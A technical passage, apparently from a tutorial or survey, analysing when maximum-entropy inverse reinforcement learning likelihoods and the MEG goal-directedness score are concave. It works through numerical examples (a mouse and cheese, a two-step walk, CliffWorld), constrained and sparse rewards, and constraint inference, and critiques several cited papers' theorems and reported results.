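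The problem becomes worse if someone requires β ≥ 0, perhaps because a negative degree of rationality seems meaningless. Suppose that θ points in a direction that predicts π worse than chance does, so θ·∇L(0) < 0. At β = 0, changing θ has no effect, and increasing β makes the fit worse. By concavity, for any θ′ near θ and any β > 0,

L(βθ′) ≤ L(0) + β θ′·∇L(0) < L(0).

So β = 0 is a local maximum, with a score of 0.

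Suppose the mouse's utility is θ if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The search starts at β = 0.5 and θ = −1 with a learning rate of 1. The first step moves to β = 0.08 and θ = −0.79. The second would take β to −0.17, so the constraint β ≥ 0 resets it to 0, where the search gets stuck. The search returns a score of 0 nats, but the correct score is 0.19. The constraint has no benefit here, because a linear family that contains U also contains −U.

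MEG allows negative β, which removes these false maxima in the linear case. Any point where both gradients are zero but the fit is not the best is then a saddle point, which can delay a search or stop one that starts exactly there. The merged form avoids these saddle points. It also avoids a division by β in the published definition of the soft Q-values, so the search can start at zero.

Negative β exposes an error in the printed version of Algorithm 2, which handles unknown utilities. The correct gradient with respect to θ is

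β ( E_π[∇U] − E_{π_β}[∇U] ),

where ∇U is the derivative of the utility with respect to θ. The factor β is missing from the algorithm and from the formula in the text that introduces it. When β is positive, the omission only changes the step size. When β is negative, it reverses the direction of the θ step. The line that updates θ also reads "θ ← β + α·g_θ", where the first term on the right should be θ.

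The mouse example shows the effect of omitting the factor β. At β = −2 and θ = −0.6, the product w = βθ is 1.2, slightly below the best value of 1.386. With a learning rate of 1, the correct updates bring w to 1.338. Without the factor β (but with the misprinted term corrected), w falls to 1.148, further from the maximum. With several features, if β is negative at a maximum, the updates without this factor push the search away from that maximum in every direction perpendicular to θ.

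In CliffWorld, β and θ can be merged. MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network with a 256-unit hidden layer to represent an unknown utility over its states. But the grid has only 40 squares, so any utility over them is a list of 40 numbers. Giving each square its own indicator feature makes the family linear, with 40 merged weights. The gradient for each weight is the expected number of visits to its square under π minus the expected number under the model. The 40 weights can represent any utility the network can, so the global maximum of this concave problem is at least as high as any score the network can reach.

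### What concavity does not protect against

A global fit is only as informative as the features. At one extreme, they can be so rich that every policy fits perfectly. If rewards can depend freely on the state and the action, set r(s, a) = log π(a | s). At the last step, V is the logarithm of a sum of probabilities that add up to one, which is 0. The Q-values one step earlier are then log π(a | s) as well, and repeating the argument back to the start shows that the model policy is π itself. (Actions with probability zero require a limit.)

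The score then equals H(uniform) − H(π) for every policy, so it measures only how predictable the agent is. A deterministic agent gets the maximum score whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues note this and conclude that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

Their remedy is to define the utility over variables other than the agent's actions, such as states, but this is not always enough. The features in the last row of the table for the walk describe only positions, yet they reach the ceiling because each new position reveals the step that led to it. The same happens in any environment whose state records the whole history. For example, when an agent writes a document word by word, a reward on the text so far can encode the probability of the latest word. A practical test is to score a few arbitrary deterministic policies with the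 same features. If they score as high as the agent, the agent's high score is not evidence about its goals.

The features can also be too limited or the wrong ones. If the only feature is whether the mouse moves left, the mouse scores 0 even if it always finds the cheese, because the cheese is on the left only half the time. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables when an agent follows instructions.

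On the walk, the feature "ends at 0" scores 0.495 and "ends at +2" scores 0.446, so when each feature is used alone, avoiding the starting point predicts this agent better than reaching +2 does. Both scores are global maxima, and concavity is not a reason to prefer either description of the goal.

A good fit in one setting also doesn't guarantee a good fit elsewhere, because the score covers only the states that the agent visits. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early choice sends them to different regions. Suppose two walkers both follow π from +1 and −1, but one always steps right first and the other always steps left first. With the feature "ends at +2", the first walker scores 1.07 nats and the second scores 0.29.

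They suggest studying behaviour under interventions to separate true goals from goals that only happen to fit. Linear rewards make one such test easy. If the agent acts in several environments described by the same features, the sum of the log-likelihoods is concave in w because each term is. A researcher can fit one shared reward to all the environments and compare its score with the sum of the scores from fitting each environment separately.

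If a mouse seeks cheese 80% of the time in one grid and avoids it 80% of the time in another, the separate scores are 0.19 each but the shared score is 0. Comparing the scores shows that the apparent goal has changed, but this works only across the environments included in the comparison.

### Scores that fit no reward

The measures that don't fit a reward take the goal as given, so they don't need the concavity result. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* divides an agent's improvement over random action by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy height measurements. The researchers separately test how accurately the model estimates heights, then simulate towers built with errors of that size.

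An unskilled agent that does its best can therefore get the full score of 1, whereas its erratic choices would lower a likelihood-based score. Most of the models tested scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares the moves of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the optimal policy, and also trains classifiers to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map, so many errors may reflect a mistaken map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. A likelihood computed on the real grid would count those moves as evidence against the goal.

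## Rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so the proof of concavity does not cover a reward that a network computes. However, a list of reward values, one for each state-action pair, is a linear reward with indicator features. The expected log-likelihood L is therefore concave in the reward values, whatever formula produces them. If L is not concave in the parameters θ, the cause is the nonlinear map from θ to those values.

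The second derivative of L separates the two effects. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s, and let ρ_θ(s, a) be the same count for the model. As θ moves in some direction, the second derivative of L is

(second derivative of L through the reward values alone) + Σ_{s,a} [ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] r″(s, a),

where r″ is the second derivative of the reward in that direction. The first term is never positive. The second can have either sign. It is zero for a linear reward, because r″ = 0, and also wherever the model's counts match the agent's. A nonlinear reward therefore causes trouble mainly where the model still fits badly.

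### A squared reward

Suppose an agent makes one decision between two actions. The first has reward θ², the second has reward 0, and the agent takes the first 80% of the time. Then

L(θ) = 0.8θ² − log(1 + e^(θ²)),

with slope 2θ(0.8 − q), where q is the model's probability of the first action. The slope is zero when θ² = log 4, which gives two maxima at θ = ±1.18 with a score of 0.193 nats. It is also zero at θ = 0, where L has a local minimum. Gradient ascent that starts at θ = 0 stays there and returns a score of 0. Noise from sampling doesn't help, because the factor 2θ multiplies every sampled gradient too.

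If the agent takes the first action only 30% of the time, the best fit is θ = 0, with a score of 0. The reward θ² cannot be negative, so it cannot penalize the action. A linear reward would score 0.082.

A concave reward such as −θ² has the same problems. Subtracting θ² from one action's reward has the same effect on the choice as adding θ² to the other's, so only the roles of the actions are swapped.

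| Reward for the first action | How often the agent takes it | Maxima | Best score in the family | Best score with a linear reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ² | 80% | θ = ±1.18 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| θ² | 30% | θ = 0 | 0 | 0.082 |
| −θ² | 20% | θ = ±1.18 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| −θ² | 80% | θ = 0 | 0 | 0.193 |

The likelihood stays concave when the reward is affine in its parameters, meaning it is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term without parameters. That term adds no curvature, but with it, zero weights no longer give the uniform policy, so the score can be negative.

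Some rewards that are not affine also give a concave likelihood. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the reward log(Φ(θ)/Φ(−θ)) makes the model take the first action with probability Φ(θ), and log Φ is a concave function. But this depends on the scale of the reward. With a fixed rationality parameter β and a reward f(θ) for the first action, the second derivative of L is

β(p − q) f″ − β² q(1 − q) f′²,

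where p is the agent's probability of taking that action. As β approaches zero, q approaches one half and the first term dominates. If f″ is positive anywhere, L curves upward there for an agent that always takes the action. If f″ is negative anywhere, L curves upward there for an agent that never does. Only an affine reward gives a concave likelihood for every agent and every β.

Algorithm 2, MacDermott and colleagues' method for unknown utilities, can miss the global maximum even when the utility is a convex function of θ. Their warning is weaker and covers only non-convex utilities. The algorithm can fail, for example, when the utility is θ² and the agent chooses the first action 30% of the time. Because β can be negative, the reward βθ² can be too, and the correct score is 0.082. Starting from β = 1 and θ = 1, gradient ascent with small steps drives θ to 0 while β settles near 0.71, and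 the score is 0. This is only a local maximum, since any small change in β or θ leaves βθ² at zero or makes it positive, which fits worse. A search from β = 0.5 and θ = 1 takes β below zero and finds the correct score. The warning should cover every utility that is not affine in θ (and even an affine one needs β merged with the weights).

### Non-concave likelihoods without false maxima

A likelihood can fail to be concave and still have only one peak. For the agent that takes the first action 80% of the time, let the reward be log θ with θ > 0, so that θ is the odds the model gives to that action. Then

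L(θ) = 0.8 log θ − log(1 + θ).

This function curves upward for θ above about 8.5, so it is not concave. It has only one peak, at θ = 4, because L is concave in log θ and log θ takes every real value exactly once. In general, relabelling all the weights of a linear family neither adds nor removes a peak if the relabelling is one-to-one and continuous in both directions.

Relabelling the parameter can still slow a search down. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent on the odds takes about 27,000 steps to get from θ = 100 to θ = 10, while gradient ascent on the log-odds gets between the same two points in 15 steps. Relabelling can also add a point where the search stalls. For example, if the reward is θ³, the slope of L is zero at θ = 0, even though L has no peak there.

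False maxima can appear when the family covers only part of the space of rewards, or when many parameter values give the same reward. Neural networks often have both properties. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of these networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If a single ReLU with input θ supplies the reward, every negative θ gives a reward of 0 and a slope of 0. A search that starts at θ = −1 then returns a score of 0 for the agent that should score 0.193.

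### Lower bounds in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms in CliffWorld, the 4 by 10 grid from the previous section. The agent starts in the top left corner, and its goal is the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind pushes the agent one extra square upward with probability 0.3. The environment's reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

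The unknown-utility score comes from the 256-unit network described earlier. It depends on the network's random starting weights, so the reported score is the mean of several runs. The table lists these scores beside the known-utility scores from the previous section. All scores are in nats and are for the optimal policies.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
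| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Each run returns the score of one utility, and the true score is the maximum over all utilities, so the algorithm gives a lower bound, as MacDermott and colleagues state. The result can be below the true score because the search may miss the best utility in the family, and because the family leaves out some utilities over the states.

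In the first row, the environment's reward is a list of 40 numbers with only three distinct values, which a network of this size should be able to represent. If it can, the true unknown-utility score is at least the known-utility score of 37.8, which comes from a concave search over β alone, so the network runs fell short of the true score by at least 3.5 nats on average.

That is more than the spread of the four unknown-utility scores, which run from 32.1 to 35.4. The results therefore don't show whether the policy for the four-square goal is more goal-directed than the policy for the one-square goal. The four-square policy has the higher reported score, but the true score for the one-square policy is at least 37.8, and nobody knows how far the search fell short of the true score for the four-square policy.

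Other conclusions need only a lower bound. With two, three and four goal squares, the unknown-utility score exceeds the known-utility score by 10.7, 16.8 and 16.5 nats. Some other utility therefore predicts these policies much better than the environment's own reward does. MacDermott and colleagues explain this by plotting how often the agent visits each square. Even when the goal is large, the optimal policy heads for the nearest part of it, so a utility that rewards only the squares in that part fits better.

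Their other experiment scores policies that act at random a fraction ε of the time.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

The gap at ε = 0.1 is probably so large because this agent makes mistakes even beside the cliff, and a fitted utility can give the cliff a smaller penalty.

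The unknown-utility score's fall as ε rises is probably real, because the upper bound H(uniform) − H(π) also falls. With four possible moves, this bound is 1.04 nats per decision at ε = 0.1 and 0.014 at ε = 0.9. Comparing two policies' lower bounds doesn't show which policy scores higher, but one certainly does if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

Two changes would tighten the bounds with little extra work. The first is to report the highest run instead of the mean, since every run with exact soft value iteration gives a valid lower bound. With sampled estimates, the highest run may be highest only by chance. The second is to refit the network's last layer. Once the hidden layer is fixed, its 256 outputs are ordinary features and the reward is linear in the final weights, so a concave search over those weights cannot lower the score.

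### Checking the reward values directly

In a small environment, a researcher can check a network's fit without relying on its parameters. The derivative of L with respect to the reward value r(s, a) is ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a). If the model's counts match the agent's for every state-action pair, the fit is the global maximum over all rewards, because L is concave in the reward values. For a utility over states, matching the visits to each state is enough.

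This check detects that the search has stalled at θ = 0 when the reward is θ². The likelihood's slope in θ is zero there, but the model gives the first action a probability of 50%, while the agent takes it 80% of the time.

When the match is only approximate, the counts still give an upper bound on the score. If every reward in the family lies between −R and R, the score is at most

(score found) + R Σ|ρ_π − ρ_θ| − Σ(ρ_π − ρ_θ) r,

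where r is the fitted reward and both sums run over all state-action pairs. If the search stops at θ = 1.1 in the first example and R = 2, the true score lies between 0.190 and 0.273. In CliffWorld, a comparison of visits over 40 squares would show how much the network runs could have missed. In a large environment, a network of ordinary size can rarely match every count, and the bound may be too loose to help.

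### Convergence to a stationary point

Researchers have also proved guarantees that do not need a linear reward. The one from Zeng and colleagues covers any reward that is smooth enough in θ. It makes two main assumptions:

- Under every policy, the distribution over states approaches a long-run distribution at a geometric rate.
- The gradient of the reward with respect to θ is bounded, and it changes at a bounded rate as θ changes.

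Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient of L shrinks like 1/√K after K steps, so the search approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. For a nonlinear reward, that point may be a false maximum, or a point like θ = 0 in the first example.

The theorem also shows that the working policy approaches the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, with the average largest gap in log-probability shrinking at a rate of 1/√K. This supports using the result as a lower bound but gives no upper bound. The theorem's assumptions exclude many ordinary networks. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on, and if several layers are trained together, the gradient for one layer grows with the weights of the others. The theorem also assumes exact soft Q-values, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under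 Overparameterization*, consider unrealistic in practice.

### Very wide networks

Zhang and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, in which the search adjusts only the weights into the hidden layer. They write the likelihood as

L(θ) = min over π′ of { expected reward of π − expected reward of π′ − H(π′) }.

They prove in Theorem 3 that, for each fixed π′, the expression in braces is concave in θ up to an error of order m^(−1/2). A minimum of concave functions is concave, so they conclude that stationary points are globally optimal as m goes to infinity. Their algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−8) steps to reach an error of ε, so halving the error takes 256 times as many steps. The convergence result also has an error from the network's width that shrinks like m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many units.

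They assume fast mixing. They also assume that a simplified linear version of the soft Q-network behaves well under soft value iteration, and that inputs rarely fall close to any given plane through the origin. The last assumption suits continuous states but fails in a gridworld whose input vectors have more dimensions than there are actions. In such a gridworld, a single square has positive probability, and some plane through the origin contains all its inputs.

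As printed, Theorem 3 applies to all values of θ. This cannot be right, because multiplying every weight by ten also multiplies this network's rewards, and any violation of concavity, by ten. The error therefore cannot depend on m alone, so the theorem needs a limit on how far the weights move.

With such a limit, the theorem holds but is weak. Zhang and colleagues show that moving the weights a distance D changes any reward by at most D/√m. For a fixed D, the permitted error is of the same order as the entire change in the reward, so even a strongly curved reward could satisfy the inequality.

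For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the rewards of the two actions must differ by log 4 ≈ 1.39. A wide network starts with a difference near zero, so its weights must move at least 0.69√m. Their initial length is about √m, so they move by at least 69% of that length at any width. That is too far to assume that the network still behaves like a linear function of its weights.

The theorem would not certify a score from a network of ordinary size. For 256 units, m^(−1/2) is 0.06 before multiplying by an unstated constant, while the mouse's score is only 0.19. Zhang and colleagues leave networks of finite width to future work. Also, with a finite dataset and random transitions, the objective they analyse is J, from the section on finite samples, not the sample log-likelihood.

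Their experiments do use ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units. A policy learned from a single expert trajectory earned 5,074 points with a simulated running robot, compared with the expert's 5,098. With a four-legged robot, the learned policy earned 4,920, compared with the expert's 5,926. These scores measure how well the policy performs the task, so they don't show whether the search found the highest likelihood.

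### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Concavity is not the only property that rules out false maxima. A function g to be minimised, with minimum g*, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition if there is a constant c > 0 such that

½‖∇g(θ)‖² ≥ c (g(θ) − g*)

for every θ in the region of interest. If the gradient is zero, g must equal g*, so every stationary point is a global minimum. A researcher who knows c can also turn a small gradient into a bound on the remaining error.

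In the odds example, g = −L satisfies the condition with c ≈ 0.001 for θ between 1 and 10, although L is not concave on that whole interval. If the gradient there is 0.001, L is within 0.0005 nats of its maximum. The reward θ² violates the condition because at θ = 0 the gradient is zero but the fit is 0.193 nats below the best.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, prove that this condition holds for a different objective. Their network represents soft Q-values, from which they later compute the reward. The objective adds the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions to the squared Bellman error. The Bellman error is the difference between a Q-value and the sum of the reward and the discounted soft value of the next state. They apply the Bellman term only to an "anchor" action in each state, and they assume that action's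 reward is known. The method doesn't require an estimate of the transition probabilities.

They assume that the agent is soft-optimal and that the network can represent its true Q-values. Their main technical assumption is that small changes in the weights can adjust the network's outputs independently at all the sampled states, throughout the region the search covers. They show that sufficiently wide networks with smooth units meet this assumption with high probability. Under these assumptions and with suitable step sizes, the gap between the objective on the recorded data and its lowest value shrinks like 1/T after T steps.

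This guarantee is of little use for a goal-directedness score. A network that can set every Q-value independently can reproduce any policy, and some choice of the remaining rewards then satisfies the Bellman equation. As with rewards that depend freely on the state and the action, the score would then measure only how predictable the agent is. If each recorded state occurs only once, the fitted score on the recordings approaches its maximum, log |A| per decision, for any agent. This flexibility isn't a problem for Kang and colleagues, because they already assume the agent is soft-optimal and want to recover its reward.

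Whether a network of ordinary size meets the assumption about independent outputs depends on the data. In a simulated bus-engine problem, a manager decides whether to replace an engine at each of 20 mileage levels. The network has two hidden layers of ten units, and its roughly 150 weights have to adjust only 40 Q-values, so the assumption can hold. With 1,000 recorded trajectories, the estimated rewards were off by 0.52% on average.

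In a harder version, Kang and colleagues add 100 irrelevant variables to the state. Almost all of the 80,000 training observations then have different states, so a network with roughly 1,150 weights has to produce about 160,000 Q-values. The assumption must fail, because a network cannot adjust more outputs independently than it has weights. The average error was still only 11%, so the method can work well where its guarantee does not apply.

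## Tabular rewards under constraints

A tabular reward is linear in indicator features, so its expected log-likelihood is concave and hill-climbing finds the best table. Local maxima that are not global can appear only if the allowed tables are restricted to a non-convex set.

An unrestricted reward table can fit too much, which is one reason to restrict it. Suppose the two-step walk has a separate reward for each of the positions +1, −1, +2, 0 and −2. An agent that always follows any one of the four paths then gets the maximum score of 1.386 nats. If only one position may have a non-zero reward, always walking RR or LL still scores 1.386, but always walking RL or LR scores only 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative to leaving the agent's actions out of the utility. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in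 AI Systems*, use sparse rewards, which are non-zero on only a few transitions, to keep convoluted rewards from explaining a policy. They sample many such rewards, compute near-optimal policies for them, and train a classifier to estimate how much more likely a given policy is under this procedure than under a less selective one. Their measure averages over rewards, so they don't need to search for the best one.

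Restrictions also make a fitted goal easier to interpret. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that people can easily understand a reward that is sparse, or one that takes one of two values depending on the region.

### Convex constraints

A set of reward tables is convex if every table on the straight line between any two allowed tables is also allowed. Restricting the fit to a convex set creates no false peaks, because if some allowed table fits better than the current one, the line towards it stays inside the set, so an allowed uphill step exists. Upper and lower bounds, non-negativity, orderings between states and equal rewards within a region all define convex sets. Any peak found under these constraints is therefore the best fit among the allowed tables, though it may differ from the best fit without constraints.

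Take the walk with the single feature "ends at +2" and require |w| ≤ 1. The unconstrained maximum is at w = 1.95, with a score of 0.446. Under the constraint, the fit stops at w = 1, where the score is

0.7 − log(3 + e) + log 4 ≈ 0.343.

The model now ends at +2 in 47.5% of runs, while the agent does so in 70%. The difference, 0.225, is the slope of L at w = 1 and also the constraint's multiplier, which is the rate at which the score rises as the bound increases. Raising the bound from 1 to 1.1 raises the score by 0.021.

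In general, if the constraints are g_i(w) ≤ 0, the best fit satisfies

μ(π) − μ(π_w) = Σ_i λ_i ∇g_i(w),

where the multipliers λ_i are non-negative, and zero for constraints that do not bind. A mismatch in feature expectations is therefore no longer a sign that the search stopped early. The entropy formula for the score also needs an extra term, w·(μ(π) − μ(π_w)). In the example, the drop in entropy is only 0.118 nats, and the extra term supplies the other 0.225.

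An ordering constraint can change the fit more visibly. With a free reward for each end point, the walk scores 0.606. Requiring that the reward never fall from left to right, so r(−2) ≤ r(0) ≤ r(+2), lowers the score to 0.446. The agent returns to 0 much less often than it ends at −2, so the best allowed fit makes those two rewards equal. The model ends at −2 in 10% of runs and at 0 in 20%, compared with 25% and 5% for the agent, so both are off by the multiplier, 0.15. Requiring only that the rewards at −2 and 0 be equal gives the same fit. The model then matches how often the agent ends in either of the two states, but not how often it ends in each.

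Requiring rewards to be non-negative often has no effect on a full table. If all runs have the same length, adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all non-negative without changing the policy.

Subtracting a convex penalty from the maximum-entropy likelihood also gives a concave objective. *RIZE* (2025) restates a general form of this objective from Ho and Ermon, in which the penalty is a convex function ψ of the reward. A convex constraint is the special case in which ψ is zero for allowed rewards and infinite for all others.

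A free rationality parameter can undo a constraint. The model in MEG depends only on βw, so β = 1.95 and w = 1 recover the unconstrained fit. A bound on the size of the rewards therefore does not change a MEG score. Multiplying by a positive β preserves an ordering, but a negative β reverses it. The allowed values of βw then form the original set together with its mirror image, which is usually not convex. For example, if the reward at −2 is fixed at zero and the rewards at 0 and +2 must be non-negative, the best score is 0.446 with positive β and 0.495 with negative β. Both are local maxima, so the solution is to fit each sign separately and keep the higher score.

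### A reward on a single state

The constraint that only one end point may have a non-zero reward is not convex. If one table has a non-zero reward only at end point +2 and another only at end point 0, their average has non-zero rewards at both, which violates the constraint. The allowed tables form three lines that meet at the table where every reward is zero.

| State with the reward | Best reward | Score (nats) |
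| --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | 1.95 | 0.446 |
| 0 | −2.94 | 0.495 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |

Penalising state 0 gives the best fit. But a search that has reached the best reward for state +2 can reach that fit only by passing through the zero reward, where the score is 0. The slopes at the zero reward are equal in size, +0.45 for state +2 and −0.45 for state 0, so they don't show which direction is better.

If rewards must be non-negative, rewarding +2 is the best choice, since the optimal reward for the other two states is zero. This restriction has no effect on MEG, which allows a negative β that turns a positive reward at 0 into a penalty. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed variant that makes the score negative when the policy does worse than random on the utility. Under that variant, a positive reward at 0 would score −0.495, and rewarding +2 would score highest.

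Once the goal states are fixed, finding the best reward for them is a concave problem, so fitting every possible set of goal states is guaranteed to find the best one. With n states and k goals, this takes "n choose k" fits. On the 40 squares of CliffWorld, it takes 40 fits for one goal, 780 for two and 658,008 for five. A search can skip many of these fits because no set of states scores higher than a larger set that contains it. For example, if a set of ten squares scores lower than the best pair found so far, no pair within those ten can be the best.

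Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use enumeration of this kind to decide whether a moving object in a gridworld is better described as an agent or as a device that only reacts to what is in front of it. They consider four candidate goals, each with a reward of 1 at one coloured balloon and 0 elsewhere, and solve one decision process per goal. Their model agent takes a best action with some fixed probability and otherwise errs at random, so it isn't soft-optimal. They also average the likelihood over the four goals instead of taking the maximum. With equal weights, the average is at least a quarter of the best likelihood, so averaging lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats in total. If the candidates were all pairs of squares in CliffWorld, the reduction would be at most log 780 ≈ 6.7 nats. This is a reasonable penalty for trying many goals on the same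 recordings, and taking the maximum omits it.

Rewards limited to the values 0 and 1 also form a non-convex family. Three end points give eight such tables. If β is free, they give the same three scores as before, because rewarding both +2 and −2 is equivalent to penalising 0. If β is fixed at 1, the order changes, and rewarding +2 alone scores 0.343 while rewarding both +2 and −2 scores 0.330.

Forty squares allow about a trillion tables of zeros and ones, too many to fit one by one. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 makes the problem convex and gives an upper bound on the score of the best zero-one table. In the walk with β = 1, the best table in this larger family scores 0.360, with a reward of 0.45 at −2. A researcher could therefore establish that rewarding +2 alone is within 0.018 nats of the best zero-one table without trying the others. With a free β, the larger family contains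 every table up to scale and a constant, so the upper bound rises to 0.606.

### Weights of fixed length

The scale of a reward is often arbitrary, so an analyst may require the weight vector to have length 1. The allowed vectors then form a circle or a sphere, and the straight line between two of them passes through the inside, where vectors have length less than 1.

Suppose an agent meets context A in 90% of runs and context B in 10%. In each context it picks one of two options with equal probability. The weights w_A and w_B are the rewards for the first option in each context, and the second option has reward 0. Then

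L(w) = 0.9 [w_A/2 − log(1 + e^(w_A))] + 0.1 [w_B/2 − log(1 + e^(w_B))].

Without constraints, the maximum score is 0, at zero weights. If the weight vector must lie on the circle of length 1, at least one weight is non-zero, and this lowers the score least in the rare context, B. The score therefore has two maxima on the circle, at w_B = 1 and w_B = −1 with w_A = 0, both with a value of −0.012. Along the circle between them, the score falls to −0.108.

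If the agent picks the first option in context B 60% of the time, the score peaks at −0.002 when w_B = 1 and at −0.022 when w_B = −1. A search that starts near the lower peak stays there. Both scores are negative, although the agent's slight preference should give a score of 0.002.

Requiring a length of at most 1 avoids this problem, because a disc is convex. If the unconstrained best fit is longer than 1, the best fit in the disc lies on the circle anyway. If β is free, the simplest method is to fit w without limiting its length and then divide it by its length, which leaves the score unchanged.

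### Forbidden states

An agent may avoid a place because it can't or isn't allowed to go there, rather than because the place has a low reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward as known and look for the forbidden states, actions or features that make the recorded behaviour most probable. They use the path model for deterministic environments. Adding a constraint removes the paths that violate it from the model's normaliser Z and leaves the rewards of the recorded paths unchanged. If the removed paths had total probability p under the old model, the log-likelihood per recording rises by −log(1 − p). The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any recorded path.

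In the walk, the model fitted to "ends at +2" takes the path LR with probability 0.1, but the agent never does. Forbidding a step right from −1 raises the score by −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, from 0.446 to 0.551. Refitting the weight then raises the score to 0.567.

If the agent took LR even once in a thousand runs, this constraint would give the recordings zero probability. Scobee and Sastry accept this and require every recording to respect the constraint. They also warn that with no limit on the constraints, the best choice is to forbid everything that doesn't appear in the recordings. Any deterministic agent would then get the maximum score, as it does when rewards can depend on its actions in any way.

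Their remedy is to add constraints one at a time. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the probability that a path of the current model meets each candidate state, action or feature at least once.
2. Forbid the candidate with the highest probability among those that no recording meets.
3. Stop if the fit improves by less than a threshold.

They measure the improvement as a fall in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the gain in log-likelihood per recording. Their threshold is 0.1, so they accept a constraint only if it removes at least 9.5% of the model's probability, which the constraint in the walk barely does.

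Finding the best set of several constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds, the greedy algorithm has removed at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and falls towards 63% as i grows. The theorem bounds the probability removed, so it gives a weaker guarantee for a score in nats. If the best pair removes 99% of the probability, it adds 4.6 nats, while the greedy pair might remove only 74% and add 1.4.

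In a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated recordings, the algorithm found most of the true constraints. It missed a forbidden diagonal move that agents would almost never have chosen anyway. With recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it located the obstacle but also marked three free squares.

Concavity can still help here. In a deterministic environment, forbidding a state is the limit of an ever larger penalty on it. The best unrestricted reward table therefore scores at least as high as any combination of state rewards and forbidden states. Only the limit on how many states may be forbidden makes the search hard.

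When transitions are random, an agent may land in a forbidden state without intending to. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) replaces the path model with causal entropy and adds chance constraints, which allow a limited risk of violation.

These methods need a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, do not require a known reward. They assume several types of expert, each with its own linear reward, who share one set of forbidden states. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which type produced each recording, updates each type's reward weights, and greedily adds forbidden states.

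Each weight update is a concave problem when the forbidden states and the estimated types are fixed, but the whole likelihood is not concave because it contains the logarithm of a sum over types. For example, swapping the weights and proportions of two types gives a second solution that fits equally well.

On a 5 by 5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.027 in the recovered constraints, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Modelling several objectives probably explains little of this gain, because the error in their ablation was 0.0267 with one type of expert and 0.0233 with two. The ablation's average log-likelihoods, about −203.7 per recording in both cases, are hard to interpret. Choosing randomly among five actions gives a log-likelihood of about −80 even for 50 moves, the longest run they describe. The model always allows zero weights and no forbidden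 states, which gives roughly random action, so the log-likelihood at a global maximum could not be far below that of random choice.

Their algorithm also marks free squares as forbidden when no expert happened to visit them. A square that experts visit in 10% of runs is missing from 12% of samples of 20 runs. If the model also visits that square in 10% of runs, forbidding it adds about 0.105 nats per run to the log-likelihood, enough to pass a threshold of 0.05.

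### Penalties that favour sparse rewards

A common substitute for limiting the number of nonzero rewards is to subtract λ Σ|r(s)| from the log-likelihood. This L1 penalty is convex, so the objective stays concave. Unlike a quadratic penalty, it can set rewards to exactly zero.

On the walk with a reward for each end point, the solution for λ below 0.45 is

r(+2) = log(2.8 − 4λ), r(0) = log(0.1 + 2λ), r(−2) = 0.

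For larger λ, all three rewards are zero. The number of non-zero rewards jumps from two to none, and no λ leaves exactly one. Getting a reward on a single state requires dropping the smaller of the two and refitting the other.

| λ | r(+2) | r(0) | Score as fitted | Score after refitting both | Score after refitting only the larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | −1.20 | 0.553 | 0.606 | 0.495 |
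| 0.3 | 0.47 | −0.36 | 0.311 | 0.606 | 0.446 |

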